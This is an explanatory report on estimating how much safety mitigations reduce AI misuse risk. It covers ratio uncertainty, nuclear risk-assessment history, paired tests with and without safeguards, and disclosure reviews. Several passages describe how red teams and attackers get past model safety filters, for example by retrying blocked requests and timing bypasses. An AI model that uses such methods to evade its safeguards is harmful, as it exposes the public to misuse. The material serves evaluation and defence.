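An error that cancels in a percentage can still determine whether a company meets a fixed limit. Suppose a company has promised to keep the added loss below $20 million a year and estimates it at $7.4 million. If every damage figure is five times too low, the added loss is actually $37 million and the company breaks its promise, even though the filter is as effective as the company claimed. The company meets the limit only if it has understated the losses by a factor of less than about 2.7, and readers cannot check that from the 71% figure.

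### How much of the error is shared

In practice, estimates of risk before and after mitigation share only some of their errors. Both may take the cost of an attack from the same insurance data, so a mistake in that data affects both. The rate at which criminals get round the filter is used only in the estimate after mitigation, so a mistake in that rate affects only that estimate.

The effect of partly shared errors is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Suppose both estimates of added loss are equally uncertain, the logarithms of their errors follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between those logarithms. If σ is the standard deviation of each logarithm, the standard deviation for the ratio is

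σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If each estimate has a 90% range that extends tenfold either side of its central value, the 90% range for the ratio of the two estimates extends by a factor of 10^√(2 × (1 − ρ)) either side, where ρ is the correlation between their errors on a log scale.

| Correlation between the errors | Uncertainty in the ratio, either side | Added loss after the filter, compared with before |
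|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26-fold | 99% lower to 7.4 times as high |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 97% lower to 2.9 times as high |
| 0.9 | 2.8-fold | 90% lower to 20% lower |
| 0.99 | 1.4-fold | 79% lower to 60% lower |

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the ratio is much less certain than either estimate, and the assessor could not say whether the filter helps. The ratio is more certain than the individual estimates only when the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the reduction could be from 20% to 90%. The assessor should therefore give a range with the 71% figure, even though both estimates come from the same model.

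A Monte Carlo simulation preserves shared errors if it draws each shared quantity once and uses it in both calculations. A draw that doubles the cost of an attack should double it both before and after the filter. Drawing the two costs separately would sometimes pair a high cost before the filter with a low cost after it, and the difference would look like an effect of the filter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), recommends this kind of matching when several parts of a reactor model depend on the same parameter.

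Matched draws reflect the assessor's beliefs about which errors are shared, but they are not evidence that those beliefs are right. For example, if the attackers who get round the filter also do the most damage, the damage per attack is a different quantity before and after the filter is added, and the assessor should not use one draw for both.

### Why levels offer less protection

Converting the losses to levels removes most of the benefit of cancellation. On the loss bands used for the risk matrix earlier, where level 3 starts at $10 million and level 4 at $100 million, the ransomware scenario gives these results for total loss:

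| Case | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $36 million | $17.4 million | 52% | Stays at 3 |
| Damage five times higher | $180 million | $87 million | 52% | 4 to 3 |
| A much weaker filter | $10.5 million | $9.5 million | 10% | 3 to 2 |

The same filter seems useless in one row and effective in the next only because the losses fall in different places relative to the boundaries.

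The width of the bands determines how often a reduction changes the level. If a loss is equally likely to be anywhere in a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, a 52% reduction moves it to a lower band about a third of the time, and a 71% reduction moves it a little over half the time. Only a reduction of at least 90% is certain to change the level, and even this doesn't hold for losses that start in the open-ended top band or the lowest band.

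The added loss shows the same sensitivity. On the original figures, the filter lowers it from high to moderate. If damage were three times higher, the filter would lower it from $78 million to $22 million, and it would stay high. If damage were five times higher, the filter would lower it from critical to high. The levels alone therefore don't reliably show the size of the effect.

Levels partly preserve the direction of a change. If a strict assessor rates everything one level too high, a fall from 3 to 2 becomes a fall from 4 to 3. On a four-level scale, a real fall from 4 to 3 would disappear because both ratings would be 4, but a consistent bias can't turn a fall into a rise. This holds only if the assessor applies the scale the same way both times, and the repeated ratings of software flaws described earlier suggest that many people don't.

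### What a set of paired levels can show

A company that rates many scenarios before and after mitigation can test whether the levels tend to fall. Suppose 12 scenarios change level, 10 moving down and two moving up. If the safeguards had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 0.04

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get zero, one and two rises among 12 scenarios, and 4,096 is the number of possible outcomes. Doubling the result includes equally uneven splits in the other direction, which makes this a two-sided sign test. The usual version leaves out scenarios whose level doesn't change. If the company had rated 100 scenarios and 88 had stayed at the same level, the result would still be 0.04, so the company should also report how many didn't change.

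The test uses only the order of the levels, so it is valid for an ordinal scale. But with so few scenarios, one more rise and one fewer fall would change the p-value from 0.04 to 0.15.

The sign test assumes that the scenarios are independent, which they often aren't on an AI scorecard. If the 12 scenarios are really four groups of three, and one filter determines all three results in a group, the company has only four independent results. Even if the ratings fell in all four groups, the two-sided probability of a result that extreme by chance would be 0.125. An assessor who knows which ratings are supposed to be lower may also lower them without good evidence, and those lower ratings would look like an effect of the safeguards. To prevent this, a company could hide which set of evidence came from the safeguarded model, provided the evidence itself doesn't reveal it.

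A significant result would support a claim about the direction of the changes but not about their size. If each of the ten falls reduced the annual loss by $1 million and each of the two rises increased it by $20 million, the safeguards would have raised the total annual loss by $30 million.

### When experts disagree about the ratio

The gap between SaferAI's human and simulated experts shows that ratios can be as uncertain as absolute values. For ransomware attacks on small firms, Murray and colleagues divided each group's average estimated loss with AI by its average estimated loss without AI. The humans' ratios were much higher at both levels of AI capability, sometimes more than ten times as high.

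Both groups worked from the same baseline, so an error in the baseline can't explain their disagreement. Dividing by the baseline removes errors in the estimated level of existing crime, but not errors in someone's view of how much AI helps, because that view affects only the estimate with AI.

This matters even to an assessor who cares only about the effect of a safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline loss is $10 million and the filter halves the total loss. If the model multiplies the baseline by 20, the filter cuts the total from $200 million to $100 million, which reduces the loss added by the model by 53%. If the model only doubles the baseline, the filter cuts the total from $20 million to $10 million, which removes all of the added loss. The two groups could therefore agree that the filter halves the total loss and still report very different reductions in added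 loss.

The human experts' average was also sensitive to extreme values, and it lay above the middle half of their own distribution. In a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, this happens when the 90% range extends more than about ninefold either side of the median. A ratio of such averages largely reflects the worst cases.

SaferAI's ranges for these ratios may be too narrow or too wide. The team divided the range of losses with AI by a single average baseline, which leaves out uncertainty about the baseline and any error the two figures share. If both losses are equally uncertain, the ratio's range is too narrow when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5 and too wide when it is above 0.5.

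SaferAI's advice to use its models mainly for comparisons is still sensible when the same people made the same kind of judgement for both estimates, as when comparing how much AI helps with two attack steps. The advice is much less safe to follow when comparing a baseline drawn from past crime records with a forecast drawn from experts' opinions.

### How a narrower range can look like a lower risk

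In their scenarios of state espionage and ransomware against large companies, Murray and colleagues attribute the lower expected losses with AI to a combination of two causes.

One was the simulated experts' argument that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Each effect was small, but all four factors fell in the espionage scenario, and four drops of 10% would reduce the loss by 34%. The argument isn't very convincing, because an attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it. The simulated experts acknowledged that attackers at the highest level could limit the problem.

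The other cause was how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges for some quantities were wide and skewed. The experts saw those ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ones for the world with AI. That lowered the average even where they thought AI would change little.

Lognormal distributions show how this can happen. If a 90% range extends from the median divided by F to the median multiplied by F, the mean is

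median × e^(s² / 2), where s = ln(F) / 1.645

A larger F raises the mean without changing the median, because it adds more very large losses.

| Estimate | Median | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $10 million | $1 million to $100 million | $26.6 million |
| With AI, narrower range | $15 million | $5 million to $45 million | $18.7 million |
| With AI, range as wide as the baseline's | $15 million | $1.5 million to $150 million | $40.0 million |

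In the second row, the expert thinks the typical loss has risen by 50%, yet the mean is 30% lower than the baseline's. In the third row, the expert's median is the same as in the second, but the range is as wide in relative terms as the baseline's, and the mean rises by 50%.

The same thing could make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a company installs a useless filter and studies the threat closely only afterward. Its median estimate stays at $10 million, but its range narrows from a factor of ten to a factor of three on either side. The mean then falls from $26.6 million to $12.5 million, an apparent reduction of 53%.

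A narrower range may be justified if the new evidence has ruled out the largest losses. But if that evidence concerns the attackers or the cost of an attack, it also applies to the situation before mitigation, and the company should use it to revise both estimates. A scorecard that gives medians and ranges alongside the means would let readers see how much of a reduction comes from a change in the range.

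### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators had to decide what to do with unreliable absolute estimates in the 1970s, after criticism of WASH-1400 (the Reactor Safety Study). The study traced chains of events forwards from an initial fault and backwards from a failure, and combined the probabilities of the individual steps. No commercial reactor core had melted in several hundred reactor-years of operation, so experience could set only an upper limit on the rate of core melts.

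In 1977, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) said they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

The errors went in both directions. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which made its estimates too high. It also dealt poorly with events that disable several safety systems at once, which may have made the estimates too low. A television interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were, and he replied, "That's exactly right," according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

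The reviewers were much more positive about the study's information on the relative probabilities of different accidents. They considered it one of the study's main successes, and criticised the NRC for not using it enough to set priorities. The study had found, for example, that small leaks of coolant and human error contributed substantially to the overall risk. It had also identified a problem with a check valve as the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt in one type of reactor. Engineers could fix the valve without knowing the overall probability, and by 1978 the problem had been addressed in the affected reactors.

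These rankings could also be wrong. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. If the study underestimated fire risk, the effect would be the same as omitting the blackmail path in the ransomware example. Fixing the valve would still help, but it would remove a smaller share of the total risk than the study suggested.

The NRC largely adopted the review's distinction. In January 1979, its chairman sent Congress a policy statement and a set of instructions to staff. In the policy statement (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but they could use them to compare alternative designs or requirements if they explicitly considered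 the reviewers' criticisms.

The instructions were stricter about comparisons between nuclear power and other risks, where staff had to state how uncertain the study's results were. According to the press release for the original study, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. An error in the estimated probability of a reactor accident doesn't cancel out of that ratio when the other figure comes from, say, records of plane crashes. Estimates for two designs of the same cooling system share many more of their errors. An AI developer should be equally careful when comparing an estimate of its model's risk with the recorded number of road deaths.

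The dispute over absolute values continued. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the findings of an electricity industry research institute with those of the Lewis group, reports general agreement on most issues. But it argues that the study most likely overstated the risk, and at worst understated it by less than a factor of four. The NRC's approach let staff compare designs without first resolving this dispute.

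### Judging a change together with the total

Modern nuclear guidance goes further than the 1979 instructions by stating when a comparison is enough. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. When an operator wants to change a plant's design or procedures, the NRC first considers how much the change would alter this frequency. The larger the increase, the more information the NRC asks for about the total frequency.

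| Change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | What the operator has to show about the total |
|---|---|
| A clear decrease | Nothing |
| An increase of less than 1 in a million | No calculation, unless there are signs that the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Reasonable evidence that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

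The limits are each ten times lower for accidents that release large amounts of radioactive material early. The boundaries are deliberately approximate, and a case gets closer scrutiny as it approaches one. Operators must also meet other principles, such as keeping several independent layers of protection. NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in February 2026, lists the 2018 version of the guidance as the latest.

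According to the guidance, when a decision depends only on the change in risk, analysts should have fewer doubtful assumptions to examine, because the change being assessed affects only part of the model. They can ignore an omitted source of risk if they can show that the change doesn't affect it. This works because the NRC's limits apply to the difference in risk, and an unaffected source cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. It would not work for a rule based on a percentage reduction, as the omitted blackmail path shows.

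Taking a difference does not remove an error that multiplies every value by the same factor. If an operator's model understated all frequencies fivefold, a calculated increase of 0.5 in a million would mean a true increase of 2.5 in a million, and the operator would have to give the NRC evidence about the total frequency. Under the guidance, operators should therefore test whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the result, and should provide more detail when the result is close to a limit.

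An AI company could use similar rules for changes to a deployed model. If it adds a filter and can show that the filter doesn't cause new problems, it can conclude that the change is an improvement without estimating the total risk. If it wants to remove a filter, the size of the increase in risk would determine how much it had to show about the total. The company would also have to track the sum of its changes to avoid the "risk creep" described earlier.

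Under rules like the NRC's, releasing the filtered model would count as an increase in risk, because it raises the loss by $7.4 million a year compared with the world before release. The company would have to show that both the increase and the resulting total were small enough. A company could easily misapply the rule for decreases here by arguing that its filter cuts the added loss from $26 million to $7.4 million, so nobody needs to know the absolute level. That argument uses a release without safeguards, which never happened, as the baseline.

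## Measuring what a mitigation changes

In the ransomware example, both the $26 million before mitigation and the $7.4 million after it rest on expert judgement. A company can replace part of that judgement with a measurement by testing the same model with and without the safeguard.

### A fair pair of measurements

The earlier experiment compared 20 IT students who had the model with 20 who had only a search engine. To find out what the filter changes, the company needs a third group of 20 who use the model with the filter on. It should assign all 60 students to groups at random, and the two groups with the model should differ only in whether the filter is on.

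| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company trains the model further between the tests, and a change in its skill looks like an effect of the filter |
| Tasks | Harder tasks in the second test make the filter look better than it is |
| Effort | Testers try each request ten times without the filter but only once with it, which exaggerates its effect |
| Raters | A stricter second rater counts fewer answers as harmful |
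| Time period | Attack tools improve before the company tests the filter, which hides part of its effect |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives similar advice for comparing the capabilities of two models. Developers should test both at comparable stages of training, use the same prompting techniques and repeat each test with varied wording. They should also check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. Refusals interfere with measuring capability, but they are part of the effect a company wants to measure when it tests safeguards.

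The version without safeguards may be hard to obtain. A company can switch off a separate filter, but not a tendency to refuse that it has trained into the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards may never have existed. The company then has to train a "helpful-only" version. That extra training could also change the model's skills, so the company should check that both versions do about equally well on harmless tasks of the same kind.

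Suppose that in each group of 20 students, 2 succeed with a search engine, 9 with the unfiltered model and 4 with the filtered one. The model adds seven successes without the filter and two with it, so the filter removes 71% of the added successes and lowers the model from level 2 to level 1 on the scale used earlier. But the groups are so small that if the filter had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 9 and 4 about 18% of the time. With 100 students in each group and the same success rates, that probability would be below 1 in 1,000.

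### What each half shows

A test without safeguards estimates what attackers could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. A test with safeguards shows how much help users can currently get. Because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, Bowen and colleagues treat the result with safeguards as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause.

Either result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe, but the harm could be severe once somebody gets past the refusals. A model that answers every dangerous request looks alarming, but its answers may be useless. Bowen and colleagues set out four cases:

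| | Refuses dangerous requests | Answers dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities found | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capabilities found | May be safe to offer through the company's own servers, if the company protects the model from theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

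One objection to running both tests is that a company needs only one convincing argument for safety. If tests show that the model can't help an attacker, whether it refuses hardly matters for the release decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that safety tests should also help companies plan, since safeguards that don't matter for this model may be essential for the next. That is a good reason to run both, but capability tests can still sometimes be enough to justify a release. Refusal tests alone can't justify releasing a model that might be dangerous, because nobody would know how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

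### FAR.AI's review of company disclosures

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reviewed what six developers had disclosed about their models. They found that few had reported results from both before and after mitigation. Their later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), lists seven systems.

| Developer and system | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
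|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | A "medium" risk rating, with details promised later | No details |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | Results for a "low-refusal" version | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | A statement that refusals had increased, without rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence about finding no meaningful uplift, which doesn't identify the version tested | Same sentence |
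| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | None | A basic evaluation |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None |

The entry for Deep Research was out of date when the summary appeared in July 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum had already cited the system's safety report in April. The review covers systems from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't show what companies disclose about their 2026 models.

The companies that did test models without safeguards described them in unclear terms. Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" version refused, and models that Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI institute, mostly tested versions with safeguards, perhaps because they had no access to the others. Bowen and colleagues want companies to share results from tests with and without safeguards with government bodies, confidentially if necessary.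 They also recommend testing how well the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

They illustrated their argument with four models. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

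| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the first column and very different in the second. With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's 50% could be off by about 16 percentage points, but the gap between the two models would remain. The conclusions depend on the threshold chosen. GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before release if 60% correct is too high, but all four models may be fit for release if anything up to 80% is acceptable. Bowen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary.

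The table can't show how much o1's safeguards reduced the help it gave, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and used different kinds of question for each of the two columns.

### Why a fall in harmful answers is not an equal fall in risk

Suppose a paired test shows that a filter cuts the share of harmful requests the model answers from 100% to 5%. The risk may still not fall by 95%, for several reasons.

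Attackers can try again after a request is blocked. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after three blocked requests and the attacker can't open another, the chance falls to 14%. Scoring each answer separately would not measure this effect of the ban. Attackers can also change what they ask for, so a fixed list of test requests becomes less representative over time.

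Blocked attackers may move to another company's model. In the ransomware example, the filter prevents $18.6 million of loss a year. If half of that loss reappears through a competitor's model, the company's own scorecard will still show a 71% reduction in added loss, but total losses will fall by only $9.3 million a year.

The harm may also depend on one scarce step. If an attack takes 100 answers and 99 of them are in any textbook, a filter that blocks only those 99 prevents almost nothing, even though it blocks 99% of the requests. Blocking just the remaining answer might prevent the attack. In GovAI's worm model, the scarce step is developing an elite exploit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts can misidentify such bottlenecks, and that attackers might get past one by combining two models with different strengths, even if neither model would be enough alone.

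### From effort to estimated harm

Attackers' time is a better measure for linking a safeguard to its effect on harm than the share of requests the safeguard blocks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use this measure. The example starts with novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

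Experts first write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. The developer then pays a red team to get around its safeguards and obtain useful answers. It records how long each member takes and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer without safeguards). It measures the effect of account bans separately. Instead of banning members, which would slow the main test, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time it would take to get another.

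The result is a curve showing how much extra time the safeguards cost for any number of requests. The developer combines it with estimates of how likely a novice is to succeed after a given time:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is how many a novice makes per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time that the safeguards add. If the requests take four weeks without safeguards and the safeguards add four more, a novice who spends eight weeks with safeguards is as likely to succeed as one who spends four weeks without them.

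A mitigation's effect on harm depends on how long people will keep trying. In the invented example below, safeguards double the time needed to succeed, and nobody succeeds within two weeks even without them.

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without AI | Success with AI, before mitigation | Success with AI, after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
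| 8 weeks | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 weeks | 20% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.8% |

With 100 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $1.1 million without AI, $5.2 million before mitigation and $1.8 million after it. Doubling the time needed cuts the loss added by AI from $4.1 million to $0.7 million, or by 83%. If novices were more patient, with 20% giving up after four weeks and 50% lasting sixteen, the added loss after mitigation would be $1.3 million. The red team's results would be the same, so the developer could detect this difference only by studying the novices.

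Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. For example, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. In the ransomware example, the model also attracts new criminals, so a developer would have to set the number of attempts high enough to include theirs.

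The developer releases the model only if the estimate is within a set limit. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer must fix a dangerous one within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, and with their example values the risk took three months to pass the limit. But a month would be far too long if the model could help someone cause the harm in a few days. The argument is also harder to make when a few answers from the model are enough, as when someone needs help with a single scarce step.

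The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its main advantage is showing which quantities a developer has measured and which it has guessed. The red team measures the extra time a mitigation adds, but experts still have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long people will keep trying.

### A forecast of biological risk with safeguards

For the worst harms, researchers have asked experts to judge the whole effect of safeguards directly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which is also the source of the earlier estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% for a human-caused epidemic. Its panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters gave estimates for 2028.

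| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same, with safeguards from AI companies and DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, safeguards cut the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the estimate without conditions. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not with the 1.5%, which assumes a different capability. But the question assumed both that AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much the AI companies' measures would achieve alone. Subtracting one median from the other also doesn't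 necessarily give the effect that the typical expert expected.

A later survey by the institute found wide disagreement about such a risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists answered a similar question. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

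One of the conditions in the first study had already been met. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it had done so by April 2025. The later panel's median risk estimate was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% the first panel gave for this condition. The two panels had different members and slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that the first panel was wrong, but it does suggest caution about reading the 1.5% as the effect of passing the test. Experts may have raised their estimates partly because they took such a result as a sign that AI in general was advancing quickly.

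### A measured ratio can be imprecise

A randomised trial can estimate uplift without relying on expert opinion, but it needs enough successes to compare the groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that modelled steps in making a virus. The organisers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from mid-2025 with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

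Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a 76% reduction in success to more than a doubling. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

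Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The estimated uplift for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Other results also pointed towards some benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The lack of a significant difference in completing the sequence is therefore not evidence that AI gave no help.

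The trial compared AI without safeguards to no AI, so it measured uplift before mitigation, not the effect of safeguards. A third group using AI with safeguards would have allowed a comparison of AI with and without them, but not a useful estimate of the share of the model's help that they remove. Nobody can calculate that share if a trial can't show whether the unprotected model helps at all. The participants also received laboratory space and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025.

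Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict the trial's results before their release. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it, more than double. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Comparing these forecasts with the results is a direct check on uplift estimates, though from only one trial.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 panel members answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The researchers also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so in the panel's judgement a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk of an outbreak. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that removed all of that uplift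 would roughly halve the risk rather than cut it by 80%.

### Competitors as the baseline

Even with a precise measurement, a company still has to decide what to compare its model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, GovAI, 2025) considers relative risk a sensible measure in general, because it can be meaningful when absolute probabilities are uncertain, but raises concerns about companies using competitors' models as the baseline. It found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 did so explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

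The developers argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the other developer's position, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

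This argument is strongest for misuse. If every criminal whom the filter blocks can switch to an equally good model without effort or expense, the filter prevents no ransomware losses. But to rely on this argument, a company would need evidence that criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. It would also have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, which companies often keep secret. Williams and colleagues point out that companies already struggle to assess their own models, and a company under commercial pressure may be inclined to underestimate its competitor's safeguards.

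The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second model that does the same exposes more people to it. For loss of control, two models with independent 1% risks have a combined risk of almost 2%, whichever company released its model first.

Total risk can also grow through many small decisions. If ten companies weaken their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total loss by 10% over its previous level, the total ends up 2.6 times as high, even though each company could truthfully report a small increase. The Frontier Model Forum's term "risk creep" describes the same process across successive models, but here no single company's records would show the full increase.

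OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it could follow a careless competitor, but total risk could still rise because every company could move to just above the weakest safeguards on the market. European transport regulators avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An AI company could still take a competitor's model into account when estimating what its own filter achieves, but it would also have to measure total risk against a baseline that doesn't move when the competitor lowers its standards.

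## Reporting bands and numbers together

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A company that followed this advice would need numerical estimates, and for most frontier AI risks an honest estimate is a wide range. The company could estimate each risk to within about an order of magnitude, then report how likely the risk is to fall in each band, rather than publish only a single word or figure.

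In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, record their reasons and produce a report card that summarises the results. But the card doesn't show how sure the assessors are that a band is right.

### Searching for hazards

The framework favours breadth over depth. Its designers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. One reason comes from nuclear power. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures before WASH-1400 pointed to seemingly minor events. Four years later, events of that kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

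To search widely, assessors work through a list of about 60 features in four categories:

- capabilities, such as reasoning and autonomy
- domain knowledge, such as software engineering or the life sciences
- affordances, such as the tools a model can use and who has access to it
- impact domains, the parts of people's lives, society or nature that it could harm.

For each feature, they suppose that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. In the ransomware example, they might suppose that the model knew far more about network security but was no better at persuading people. They also ask how the model could do harm by succeeding and by failing. For example, it could write malware that works, or malware that corrupts files so badly that even firms that pay can't recover them. Deeper assessments look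 at pairs of features, such as knowledge of malware and the ability to run programs unsupervised.

This procedure makes it harder to overlook a whole class of hazards. But the framework's specific hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the examples and miss less familiar risks.

### From a pathway to a risk level

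Assessors then describe how each hazard leads to harm. A pathway has six elements, which might look like this for ransomware:

| Element | Ransomware example |
|---|---|
| Source | The model's knowledge of software engineering |
| First hazard | The model writes working malware on request |
| Intermediate steps | Criminals send phishing emails, enter a network and spread through it |
| How the risk spreads or grows | Deliberate misuse; many small losses accumulate |
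| Final hazard | The malware locks a firm's files |
| Where the harm falls | The livelihoods of owners and staff |

Assessors can build the pathway forwards from the model or backwards from the harm. They estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, then combine the probabilities. Test results can inform the estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence of how often criminals would.

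Multiplying bands makes the result less certain than any of the individual bands. If three steps each have a probability between 10% and 100%, the whole pathway has a probability between 0.1% and 100%, which covers three of the framework's levels. An assessor who reports only one level leaves out most of that uncertainty.

The framework has nine likelihood levels, most of them a factor of ten wide, and six severity levels.

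| Severity level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

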